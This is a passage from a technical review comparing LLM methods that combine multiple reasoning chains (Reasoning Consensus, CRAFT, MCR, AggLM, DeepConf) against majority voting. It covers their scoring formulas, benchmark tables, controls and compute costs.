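The method rejected the correct step even though more chains supported it. A simplified calculation suggests why. If the premises are equally strong on both sides, the majority's weight is proportional to $\tfrac{8}{12} \times \tfrac{3}{12} \approx 0.17$ and the minority's to $\tfrac{4}{12} \times \tfrac{4}{12} \approx 0.11$. Because the method multiplies the support for an answer's steps by the votes for that answer, it rarely overturns a clear majority.

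### CRAFT: filtering the steps and writing a new chain

Ling and colleagues want to fix chains that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a chain goes from the premise that some quiet, seaworthy ships have powerful steam turbine engines to the conclusion that a ship called TS Leda has them. This doesn't follow, but the chain's final answer is still right because another fact settles the question. Their method, CRAFT, samples five chains from one model and relies on the other four not making the same mistake.

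It begins by comparing vocabulary. For each word $w$, apart from a list of common logical words, the program calculates

$$\text{TF-IRF}(w) = \overline{\text{TF}}(w)\,\log\frac{1}{\overline{\text{RF}}(w)},$$

where $\overline{\text{TF}}(w)$ is the word's average share of the words in a chain, and $\overline{\text{RF}}(w)$ is the share of all steps that contain it. The logarithm lowers the score of words that occur in almost every step. A word becomes a consensus term if its score is above 0.01 and it occurs in at least 30% of the steps.

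Each step $s$ then gets a score $x_s$, the number of words it shares with the set of consensus terms divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The program standardizes this score using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all the steps in the five chains:

$$Z_s = \frac{x_s - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

It removes any step with $Z_s < -1$. For example, if the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.12, a step that scores 0.15 has a z-score of −1.25 and is removed. This filter is unlikely to catch the miscount in the library example, because "15 days passed" and "14 days passed" use nearly the same words. It can also remove a correct step because its phrasing is unusual.

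A model next reads each remaining chain and lists which facts or earlier steps each step uses, with a confidence between 0 and 1. For a link $e$ from step $u$ to step $v$ in chain $S$, the program calculates a weight and averages it over the five chains:

$$W_S(e) = 0.7\,\text{conf}(e) + 0.3\,\text{Jaccard}(u,v), \qquad W(e) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{S} W_S(e).$$

The Jaccard term is the share of words that the two steps have in common, and a chain without the link contributes zero. The program cuts every link with $W(e)$ below 0.3, then drops any step left with no links. Since $W_S(e)$ can't exceed 1, a link found in only one chain scores at most 0.2 and is always cut. If each chain with the link contributes 0.7, at least three chains must contain the link for the program to keep it.

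The program puts the surviving steps in topological order, so that each step comes after the ones it depends on. A model then writes a new chain one step at a time. Its prompt includes the text of the merged step and, on logic problems, the share of chains that agree on it. The prompts also include the majority answer, usually with a warning that the chains can share a mistake. In some configurations, the prompt includes an instruction to write reasoning that leads to the majority's conclusion, so the explanation may partly be a justification of the vote.

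The finished chain averages about seven or eight steps and is probably easier to read than a graph. But it doesn't show which answers were rejected or how many chains supported each step. In the library example, Reasoning Consensus would display the two day counts side by side, with five chains supporting one and two supporting the other, while CRAFT would write a chain that includes only one of the counts.

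### Is agreement on steps a sign of correctness?

Some evidence for the shared assumption comes from agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) describes a test in which a model proposed each next action several times. Steps with at least 75% agreement were significantly more likely to come from successful tasks than steps with less than 50% agreement. This doesn't show that agreement identifies the correct action within a given task, since easy tasks could produce both more agreement and more success.

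Parulekar and colleagues measured how many merged steps two written chains share, as a fraction of all the steps in either. They compared the average overlap among chains with the correct answer to that among chains with the most popular wrong answer. Where Reasoning Consensus corrected a wrong majority vote, the correct chains overlapped more, by 8.4 percentage points. Where it replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer, the wrong chains overlapped more, by 6.4 points.

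These two results are nearly circular, because the method tends to change the vote only when the new answer's steps are better supported. The questions where the method and the vote were both right or both wrong are more informative. On those, correct chains overlapped only 0.8 points more than incorrect ones, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.4. Agreement on steps therefore seems to be a weak sign of correctness on most questions. This fits the method's record against majority voting, where it corrected 110 wrong answers but lost 91 correct ones.

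One reason is that good reasoning can take different routes. On tax-law questions, correct chains tend to cite the same provisions and facts, and chains share about 35% of their steps. On questions about short stories, such as murder mysteries, they share 18–26%. The method also did badly on logic questions where the right answer was "uncertain", perhaps because there are many ways to argue that nothing follows. In one case, seven chains correctly answered "uncertain" and five answered "true". The program merged four of the five "true" conclusions but only three of the seven "uncertain" ones, because their wording varied more, so it answered "true".

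### Common misconceptions

Wrong steps can also recur. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer with greedy decoding and in all fifteen sampled responses. They tested nine models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data may be one cause, though they did not test this.

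Mixing models, as Parulekar and colleagues do, should help. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is only one pair of models, and the overlap may be low just because the larger model knows more. Parulekar and colleagues found that correct chains from different models shared fewer steps than correct chains from the same model (28.5% compared with 36.9%). Agreement between different models should therefore mean more than agreement between chains from one model.

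Models from different developers can learn the same falsehood from similar data, and Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge that such an error gains weight just as a correct step does. Their method answered one medical question correctly, and its conclusion named gastroschisis, but six chains described the patient's defect as an omphalocele, a different defect of the abdominal wall. A reader who took the agreement of six chains as confirmation would accept a false step. They reply that attestation measures how well a step is corroborated, not whether it is true, and that the graph lets a reader inspect and reject a step. They suggest checking the highest-weight steps with another model or, for arithmetic and code, by running the calculation.

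Reasoning models may make agreement on a wrong answer more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. If $n$ of the sampled answers to a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

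$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With five wrong answers, four of them identical, $C$ is $12/20 = 0.6$. Turning on reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of math problems. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, so there were fewer wrong answers that could match.

Parulekar and colleagues kept the reasoning mode off in their Qwen3 chains, so agreement might be less informative with current reasoning models. However, Althoubi measured only final answers. Chains can reach the same wrong answer through different steps, and a step graph would still give that answer less weight than an answer whose chains share their reasoning.

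### Rare insights and long derivations

A step that appears in only one chain may be the one that solves the problem. In another of Ling and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the largest two-digit number $N$ for which $N$, $4N$ and $5N$ all become prime when their digits are reversed. One chain tries every number from 99 down to 80 before reaching the answer, 79. These steps are correct, but Ling and colleagues consider them redundant and expect CRAFT to remove them because no other chain contains them. The chain could have skipped these numbers, because if $5N$ were 400 or more, its reversal would end in 4 and couldn't be prime, so $N$ is at most 79. If only one of the five chains included this shortcut, CRAFT would cut the links to that step under the same rule.

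CRAFT's second filter removes between about 35% and 70% of the steps that remain after the vocabulary filter. Ling and colleagues explain that one model loses more steps than another on logic problems because its chains agree less on how to break down the same proof. Many of the steps CRAFT discards may therefore reflect a different approach rather than a mistake. On mathematics problems, a separate arithmetic check accounted for less than 1% of the removals, though this figure excludes false calculations that the other filters had already caught.

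Reasoning Consensus keeps rare steps in its full graph but gives them little weight. An answer that appears in one chain out of twelve has a weight of at most $1/12$. When both the method and majority voting were wrong, at least one chain had the right answer 80% of the time, so its reasoning was still in the graph. That figure is less reassuring because the tax-law questions have only two possible answers, so one side must be right whenever the chains disagree, and the reader still has to work out which. If no chain reaches the right answer, Reasoning Consensus can't return it, whereas AggLM once found the correct answer after all eight solutions had failed.

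Long derivations also get lower weights, because each extra step multiplies the total by another fraction. If the five "Yes" chains in the library example stated one more step between the day count and the answer, the weight of "Yes" would fall from 0.19 to 0.080, barely above the 0.076 for "No". With a second extra step it would fall to 0.033 and "No" would win, even though the same five chains stated every step.

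Parulekar and colleagues reply that competing answers are reached at similar depths, with an average gap of 0.2 steps and a standard deviation of 1.0. This is good evidence against a large bias across questions. But if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about a third of questions have a gap of at least one step, and the penalty could then decide a close vote.

### Errors in the graph itself

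Anyone reading the graph also relies on the model that extracted it. The same model extracts all twelve graphs, so if it systematically misreads a certain kind of sentence, the same error could appear in several graphs and look like agreement. When Parulekar and colleagues used a smaller model to extract and match the steps, accuracy fell slightly below that of majority voting.

The paper reports that Claude Opus 5.5 audited the extracted graphs and judged 95.3% valid. The appendix gives the same figure for an automatic format check, which tests each graph for requirements such as permitted step types, exactly one Conclusion and no cycles. A graph can pass this check and still misstate the chain. The program repaired another 4.3% of the graphs, mostly by attaching a step without premises to the nearest earlier fact, which is only a guess about the logic.

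The human checks test the content more directly, but they are small. Three people rated each of 30 extracted steps against the original text. They judged 64% fully supported, 32% partly supported and 3% unsupported. They also rated 90 pairs of steps, and agreed with the program on 83% of the pairs it had merged and 98% of those it had kept separate. If the 83% is typical, about one in six merged pairs may not make the same claim, which would make some attestation counts too high.

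The program can miss matches too. Clustering discarded 83.1% of step pairs, and a model would have accepted only 1.7% of those as the same claim. Those missed matches make up about 1.4% of all pairs, but clustering kept only 16.9%. Even if every pair it kept was a true match, it missed about 8% of the matches. That is a larger share than the 1.7% that Parulekar and colleagues take as a sign that few matches are lost. The same model also checks matches in the method itself, so the test can't reveal mistakes it makes consistently.

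Ling and colleagues tested how well a model identifies the links between steps. They rewrote 500 logic proofs with known dependencies as numbered chains and had three versions of GPT-5.4 extract the links. The versions' average scores differed by about 1%, and most proofs got a perfect score. But these proofs were clean and correct, while chains written by a model can be vague, repetitive or wrong.

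The test also leaves out the matching of steps between chains. CRAFT's extraction prompt takes one chain at a time and refers to its steps by number, so the method must also recognize when step 3 in one chain makes the same claim as step 4 in another. Ling and colleagues assume that identical steps produce identical nodes, but they do not report testing this. If the matching fails, a correct step that appears in all five chains could be treated as five different steps that each appear in only one chain, and CRAFT would remove it.

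## Benchmark comparisons between combining and voting

Reasoning Consensus and a vote over the same twelve chains were almost equally accurate, at 69.4% and 69.0%. Other aggregators have beaten voting by five points or more, but those gains are hard to interpret because an aggregator usually differs from a vote in two ways. It uses the steps of several chains, and it has a model work on the question again before answering. The most useful experiments therefore include a control in which the aggregating model reads only one chain.

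### MCR and the single-chain control

Yoran and colleagues gave MCR and majority voting the same five chains from code-davinci-002. They used between 120 and 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over at least three runs. In the control, the meta-reasoner received the usual prompt but only the greedy chain.

| Dataset | Vote, 5 chains | Meta-reasoner, 1 chain | MCR, 5 chains | Oracle score |
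|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 94.4 |
| Fermi | 38.3 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 65.1 |
| QuaRTz | 77.6 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 94.1 |
| HotpotQA | 51.3 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 65.4 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 77.5 |
| Bamboogle | 65.0 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| FEVEROUS | 67.9 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 88.0 |

MCR beat voting on every dataset, by 0.6 points on Fermi and up to 5.7 on HotpotQA. But the meta-reasoner scored 56.4 on HotpotQA with a single chain, so it gained 5.1 of those 5.7 points without combining chains. Most of the gain on QuaRTz and 2WikiMQA also came from rereading one chain.

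The scoring may explain part of this. HotpotQA answers are short phrases, and the score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that the model gave, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference answer is "Chicago" and the model writes "Chicago, Illinois", $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.67. A second model that has seen worked examples of short answers could raise the score just by trimming the wording. Yoran and colleagues don't test this.

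StrategyQA and FEVEROUS give better evidence for combining. The meta-reasoner scored lower than the vote when given one chain but higher when given five, a gain of 3.6 points on StrategyQA and 4.3 on FEVEROUS. These questions often depend on several separate facts, and one chain may lack some of them. Yoran and colleagues also sorted the questions by how closely MCR's explanation resembled the greedy chain. MCR's advantage over the single-chain control was largest where the resemblance was lowest, as one would expect if the other chains supplied useful information.

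The smallest gains could be noise. Bamboogle has 120 questions, so a 1.5-point gain is about two questions. The 0.6-point gain on Fermi disappeared on the official test set, where MCR scored 39.7 and the vote scored 39.8. But the Fermi gain grew to 3.4 points when Yoran and colleagues replaced Google Search with another retriever. MCR still led by 1.1 points on StrategyQA's test set.

MCR still beat the vote on all seven datasets, by 0.3 to 6.5 points, when the experiment was repeated with Vicuna-13B, a much weaker open model. But on StrategyQA and 2WikiMQA, MCR did worse with five chains than with one. On StrategyQA, Vicuna answered more than 24% of the questions with something like "Unknown" or "It depends", although each has a yes/no answer. Five partly conflicting chains may be harder for a weak aggregator to use than one.

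### The oracle score and lucky guesses

The last column of the table is the oracle score, the accuracy of a system that always picked the best answer among the five chains. It seems to measure how good the answers available to an aggregator are. On StrategyQA, for example, the oracle score of 94.4% seems to leave MCR more than 20 points to gain.

But StrategyQA has only two possible answers. Five coin flips would include the right one with probability

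$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 97\%.$$

Five chains with no knowledge of the subject would therefore get a higher oracle score than the real chains, which tend to repeat one another's answers. The 94.4% figure is almost no evidence of how often a chain contained a sound argument for the right answer. QuaRTz and FEVEROUS have the same problem.

Having more answer options does less to rule out lucky guesses when there are also more chains. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, Parulekar and colleagues found that at least one of twelve chains was correct for 94.4% of questions, but twelve random guesses would include the correct option 97% of the time.

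The gap on HotpotQA is more meaningful because a chain is unlikely to guess the right person or city by chance. The oracle score is 68.0, compared with 51.3 for the vote and 57.0 for MCR, so MCR closed about a third of the gap. A better aggregator could not gain all of the remaining 11 points, partly because the oracle also picks the best-worded answer, which F1 rewards. Yoran and colleagues also read 100 of MCR's HotpotQA errors and judged about a third of the answers acceptable, since the question was ambiguous or the dataset's answer was outdated or wrong.

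An aggregator that writes its own solution can also succeed where the oracle would fail, as AggLM did on the triangle problem.

### AggLM on competition mathematics

Mathematics competitions avoid the guessing problem, since most answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to guess. Zhao and colleagues tested AggLM on two years each of the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Every method received the same sets of eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. One alternative to voting was to score each solution with a reward model and return the highest-scoring one. The reward model in the table has 72 billion parameters, about forty times as many as AggLM.

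| Competition | Vote | Reward model | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

AggLM beat the vote by roughly three to five points. The untrained aggregator, the same small model with the same prompt, lost to the vote on both AIME exams and was only slightly ahead on the other two. A model of this size therefore needed training to make good use of the solutions it read. Zhao and colleagues also trained the solution model on the same problems without aggregation. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%, so additional training on mathematics doesn't explain AggLM's result.

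Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. To reduce random variation from sampling, Zhao and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem, divided them into sixteen sets, and had the aggregator answer four times for each set. This makes the averages fairly precise for these 30 problems, but another 30 problems could give different averages. The consistent direction of the results across four competitions is more convincing than the size of any single gain.

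AggLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, also beat voting when it was given solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B. Its lead over the vote was about one percentage point on each AIME and 8.4 points on HMMT 2024, where a single solution was right 41.6% of the time, the vote 44.6% and AggLM 53.0%.

A third test is weaker evidence for combining, because AggLM may have beaten the vote mostly by reasoning before it answered, which the solution model hadn't done. Zhao and colleagues turned off the solution model's preliminary reasoning, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 11.8%. The vote reached 18.1% and AggLM 30.0%. The untrained aggregator reached 28.5%, so training accounted for little of the gain. Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.9% on the same problems when it reasoned at length and answered once, without reading other solutions.

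### Clear majorities and tied votes

AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes. When a large majority of solutions agreed, it performed about as well as voting. It makes sense that an aggregator helps more when votes are split, since the votes then contain little information about which answer is correct and the solutions may contain more.

Reasoning Consensus shows the same pattern in more detail. Parulekar and colleagues tested it on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, with three runs of each. The table sorts the results by vote margin, the gap between the vote shares of the two leading answers.

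| Margin of the vote | Share of cases | Vote | Reasoning Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5.3% | 40.9 | 49.4 |
| Under 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| 25 to under 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| 50 points or more, not unanimous | 40.2% | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4 | 87.4 |

Ties account for the whole improvement. A gain of 8.6 points on 5.3% of the cases adds about 0.45 points overall, and the total lead was 0.4. In a tie, the vote picked one of the leading answers at random, so counting shared steps only had to do better than chance. The interval for the gain on ties is wide, from 0.4 to 16.9 points.

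Reasoning Consensus improved on voting for questions about tax law, science and medicine, but not for the stories or the logic questions, where correct chains have less in common. In the first three subjects, Reasoning Consensus was right and the vote wrong in 58 cases, while the vote was right and Reasoning Consensus wrong in 33. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

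The same experiment includes two methods in which models read one another's reasoning. Mixture-of-Agents, with four models and three layers, scored 70.3%, and its average varied between 68.7% and 72.1% from run to run. ReConcile scored 69.5%. Its models see one another's answers and stated confidence, can revise their answers over three rounds, and then take a vote weighted by confidence. Neither method is clearly better than Reasoning Consensus.

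Results varied more between benchmarks than these averages show. Mixture-of-Agents beat the vote by more than five points on GPQA Diamond, the medical questions and the murder mysteries. On Object Placements, another set of story questions, it lost to the vote by 4.9 points and ReConcile lost by 5.5. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that the models may have led one another to the same error. Rewriting can change far more answers than counting steps does, and those changes can raise or lower accuracy.

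### CRAFT and its extra pass

The largest reported gains over voting come from CRAFT. Ling and colleagues tested it with two inexpensive commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 500 problems from each of four datasets. FLD and ProofWriter contain logic problems, while Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench contain competition mathematics. CRAFT was the most accurate of the thirteen methods tested in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. With Gemini on ProofWriter, it scored 86.6%, compared with 61.0% for voting.

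As a control, Ling and colleagues also ran CRAFT with only one sampled chain. The table lists this run with the vote over ten chains and the five-chain version from the same ablation experiment. On ProofWriter, and on mathematics with Gemini, CRAFT also makes a few more model calls after writing the new chain, a step Ling and colleagues call a domain pass.

| Model and dataset | Vote, 10 chains | CRAFT, 1 chain | CRAFT, 5 chains | Domain pass |
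|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, FLD | 78.6 | 78.4 | 82.8 | no |
| GPT, Omni-MATH | 48.8 | 48.8 | 54.9 | no |
| GPT, OlympiadBench | 57.6 | 58.1 | 60.6 | no |
| Gemini, FLD | 89.9 | 87.1 | 89.5 | no |
| GPT, ProofWriter | 87.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 | yes |
| Gemini, ProofWriter | 61.0 | 85.4 | 87.4 | yes |
| Gemini, Omni-MATH | 55.1 | 61.8 | 62.6 | yes |
| Gemini, OlympiadBench | 63.8 | 73.8 | 75.6 | yes |

Wherever CRAFT used the domain pass, which the vote did not receive, one chain beat the ten-chain vote by between 6.7 and 24.4 points. Adding four more chains changed the result by two points at most. Without the pass, CRAFT with one chain was level with the vote or below it. This strongly suggests that the largest gains come from the domain pass, although Ling and colleagues did not test this by removing the pass alone.

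The rows without it are the better test of combining. With GPT-5.4-nano, the extra chains added 4.4 points on FLD, 6.1 on Omni-MATH and 2.4 on OlympiadBench. The OlympiadBench gain is within the variation between runs, since the full method scored 63.2% on that benchmark in the main comparison and 60.6% in the ablation. With Gemini on FLD, using five chains raised CRAFT only to about the level of the vote.

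The choice of problems may also favour CRAFT. Ling and colleagues left out problems whose answer is "unknown", arguing that a consensus method should be judged by whether it reaches the right decision. Reasoning Consensus did worst on "unknown" problems. Ling and colleagues also chose the version of ProofWriter on which their two models had the most room to improve.

### Recursive Self-Aggregation as a baseline

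Ling and colleagues tested Recursive Self-Aggregation as a baseline, with ten chains per problem. It did worse than the vote in seven of the eight combinations. On Omni-MATH with GPT-5.4-nano, for example, it scored 32.3%, compared with 48.8% for the vote and 33.7% for a single chain.

This seems to conflict with the large gain that Venkatraman and colleagues reported for the same method on ARC-AGI-2, partly because the two comparisons differ. Venkatraman and colleagues compare accuracy with and without merging, while Ling and colleagues compare merging with a vote. The model, the tasks and the number of rounds also affect the results.

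Another reason to be cautious about the poor result is that Universal Self-Consistency, which picks one of the ten responses, scored only 19.5% on the same problems in the same experiment. A random pick should score about as well as a single chain, so a method that asks for the most consistent response should not score 14 points lower. The model may have chosen badly, but there may also have been a problem with the prompt or with reading its answers. Ling and colleagues used one program to read every method's answers and counted unreadable ones as wrong, so a baseline that often left out the expected answer format would lose points.

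### Improving the vote

Comparisons with a plain count may also set the bar too low. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, kept voting but discarded chains in which the model seemed unsure. Their method, DeepConf, never reads the steps. It uses the probabilities that the model assigned while writing them. For the token at position $i$, let $P_i(1), \dots, P_i(k)$ be the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest candidates. The confidence at that position is

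$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j).$$

Confidence is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

One version averages this number over the last 2,048 tokens of each chain, keeps the most confident 10% of chains, and takes a vote weighted by confidence. With 512 chains per problem from gpt-oss-120b, it scored 99.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.0% for the plain vote. On HMMT 2025, it raised the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 69.6% to 83.9%. This gain is larger than any AggLM achieved over voting, and the method requires no training.

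The same setting lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%. In Fu and colleagues' main comparison, it beat the plain vote in eleven of the fourteen combinations of model and benchmark, though sometimes by only 0.1 points, and lost in the other three. They warn that relying on very few chains is risky if the model is biased, because it can be confidently wrong. Keeping 90% of the chains is safer but usually changes little.

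Discarding chains seems to matter more than weighting them. When Fu and colleagues kept every chain and weighted each one by its average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the plain vote's. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' 2022 result from weighting votes by probability.

DeepConf is probably the strongest argument for improving the vote before replacing it. None of the experiments with AggLM, Reasoning Consensus or CRAFT included it as a baseline, so it is unclear whether those methods would beat it on the same chains. A practical drawback of DeepConf is that it needs the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which an outside developer can't get from a company that hides the chain.

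### Comparing methods at equal cost

An aggregator should also beat a vote that uses the same amount of computation. Yoran and colleagues provide an early comparison. MCR with five chains beat a vote over fifteen on every dataset except StrategyQA, where the vote led by 74.6% to 73.6%. Since MCR makes only one short extra call, it used well under half the computation. When they also gave MCR fifteen chains, by voting over three runs, it led on all seven datasets, and its StrategyQA score rose to 76.4%.

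AggLM beat a vote over sixteen solutions on three of the four competitions while combining only eight. On AIME 2025, it required generating about half as many tokens as the vote. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train AggLM on 446,220 examples, which would matter less the more often the model was used.

Reasoning Consensus fares worse on token use. Parulekar and colleagues gave every method twelve model outputs per question, but Reasoning Consensus used 65,100 tokens per question, mostly to extract and match the steps. The vote used 15,800, Mixture-of-Agents 31,600 and ReConcile 33,600. With 65,100 tokens, the vote could have had about fifty chains. Nobody ran that comparison, but more chains would have reduced the ties from which Reasoning Consensus gets its advantage. Tied votes fell from 13.5% of questions with four chains to 5.4% with twelve.

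Their results allow a rough comparison at similar token use. With four chains, Reasoning Consensus would use about 16,000 tokens before matching any steps, slightly more than a vote over twelve chains. It scored 67.5%, 1.4 points below the 68.9% that the twelve-chain vote scored in the same run. A developer who only wants accuracy therefore has little reason to build the graph, and the case for building it depends on whether readers benefit from seeing it.

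CRAFT's compute use falls somewhere in between. It makes about 18 calls per problem, while the ten-chain vote makes 10. Ling and colleagues consider this comparable, but they report calls rather than tokens. One step of a chain is much shorter than a whole solution, so counting calls could overstate how much compute CRAFT uses.

Voting can also be wasteful. Fu and colleagues calculate that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% by voting took 511 additional chains per problem and 100 million additional tokens. A version of DeepConf that stops unpromising chains early cut generated tokens by up to 84.7%. An aggregator that saves many tokens compared with a 512-chain vote might save far fewer compared with this version of DeepConf.

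### Small models and saturated benchmarks

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best available in 2026. AggLM has 1.7 billion parameters, the chains in Reasoning Consensus come from small open models, and CRAFT used the budget versions of two commercial models. MCR's main results come from a model that predates current reasoning models. Academic teams have good reason to use such models because they need many samples per question and access to the text of each chain.

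Stronger models leave less room for improvement on the same tests. A plain vote with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, already scores 97.0% on AIME 2025, so no aggregator could add more than three points. Ling and colleagues dropped GSM8K and the logic benchmark FOLIO because both of their models scored close to the maximum without any added method, so a comparison could have shown a difference of only a point or two.

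It is therefore uncertain how much combining would add to a leading model. A more capable aggregator should be better at recognizing a sound argument that appears in only a minority of chains, and Vicuna's trouble with five chains suggests that capability matters. But a stronger model also produces more unanimous votes, and neither AggLM nor Reasoning Consensus did better than counting votes in those cases. A convincing test would use problems that the model often gets wrong and whose answers are hard to guess, and would include a single-chain control and a filtered vote using the same number of tokens.

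## Experiments that alter the chains to see what the aggregator uses

An aggregator that reads several chains can reach a correct answer in three ways. It can adopt an answer already in the chains, usually the most common one, as a vote would. It can solve the question without using the chains. Or it can combine steps from different chains into an argument that no single chain contains.

Researchers alter the chains an aggregator reads and record the effect on its answers, because a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the aggregator combined the chains or already knew the facts. For example, two chains might address whether Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros. One correctly gives the animal's weight as 1,000 kg but claims that he has lifted 1,200 kg. The other correctly gives his lift as 320 kg but puts the rhinoceros at 300 kg. Both conclude "Yes". An aggregator could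 reach the correct answer, "No", by taking the right figure from each chain or by using figures it already knew, and a benchmark would score both the same.

### How often MCR combines facts

MCR's aggregator scored 3.6 points lower on StrategyQA with only the greedy chain as input. The other four chains therefore helped, but this single-chain control doesn't show how. They add new facts but also repeat statements, so part of the gain could come from counting repeated statements. Removing the repeated lines from the context would help separate the two effects, but the published ablations don't include this test.

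MCR's gain over the control was largest on questions where its explanation least resembled the greedy chain, and the two performed about equally where the resemblance was high. Yoran and colleagues measured resemblance as the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the greedy chain, and they found the same result on all seven datasets. The pattern fits the idea that MCR uses the other chains when the greedy one is inadequate. However, an aggregator would produce the same pattern if it switched to a better chain or wrote an explanation from its own knowledge, since that explanation would also have little in common with the greedy chain.

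The most direct evidence comes from the program that looked for explanations with sentences from different chains. It treated sentences as the same if their word overlap was above 0.8 and as different if it was below 0.2, and it flagged 20% of the StrategyQA explanations and 25% of the Fermi explanations. Yoran and colleagues then read 50 of the flagged explanations from each dataset. The combined explanation was better than every individual chain in only 10% of them, and the other 90% paraphrased a single chain.

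Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all answers with a useful combination:

$$0.20 \times 0.10 = 2\%\ \text{(StrategyQA)}, \qquad 0.25 \times 0.10 = 2.5\%\ \text{(Fermi)}.$$

Useful combinations appear in about 20 of the 1,000 StrategyQA questions (2%) and 7 of the 286 Fermi questions. With so few explanations read by hand, the true share could be from about 1% to 4%. The program may also miss real combinations, for example when the aggregator rewords a fact or merges two facts into one sentence. Even if every useful combination on StrategyQA turned a wrong answer into a right one, 2% would account for just over half of the 3.6-point gain from the extra chains. Much of MCR's benefit probably comes from finding a better chain among the five.

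### Solving the problem again without the chains

MCR's control still gives the aggregator one chain to read. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) includes a control with no chains. The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and 60 problems from the 2025 AIME and HMMT competitions. Farmanfarmaian grouped sampled solutions into sets of four and sorted the sets by how many solutions were correct. For each set, the model answered once after reading the solutions and once from the problem alone, with the same settings and output limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

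| Right solutions among the four | Aggregator | Fresh solve | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When given four wrong solutions, the aggregator still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time. In the control, the same model was right more often without the solutions, so on average the wrong solutions lowered its accuracy. The aggregator had no right answer to copy, but its successes aren't clear evidence of combining, because it could have solved all of those problems from scratch.

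A model can solve more than a quarter of the problems on which it has just failed four times, partly by luck. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, four independent attempts will all fail with probability $0.7^4$, or about 24%, and a fifth attempt still has a 30% chance of succeeding.

When at least two solutions were right, reading them made the aggregator 29 points more accurate than a fresh solve. A vote scored higher than the aggregator, but the difference could be chance. The aggregator's clearest advantage over the vote came when exactly one solution was right, since a vote can then be right only through a tie-break. In that case, the test comparing the aggregator with a fresh solve was inconclusive ($p = 0.076$).

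These results come from one small model that wasn't trained as an aggregator, and Farmanfarmaian cut each solution off at its first stated answer. The evidence that all-wrong sets cause harm comes from about 20 problems where the two conditions differed, and the effect only just passed the corrected significance threshold. A trained aggregator such as AggLM might do better.

A follow-up tested whether the harm came from the content of the wrong solutions. When the model read solutions to unrelated problems, matched for length, it scored 16.4 points lower than when it solved the problems from scratch. It scored 4.5 points higher with wrong solutions to the right problem than with unrelated ones, but the interval for that difference ran from −1.8 to 11.8, so the wrong solutions may have contributed nothing useful. Of the 192 wrong answers the model gave after reading unrelated solutions, 104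 repeated an answer to another problem.

When every chain in the set was wrong, the aggregator wrote 1,737 tokens on average, compared with 8,310 when it solved the problem from scratch. The model seems to do much less work of its own when it is given finished solutions.

### When all or most of the chains are wrong

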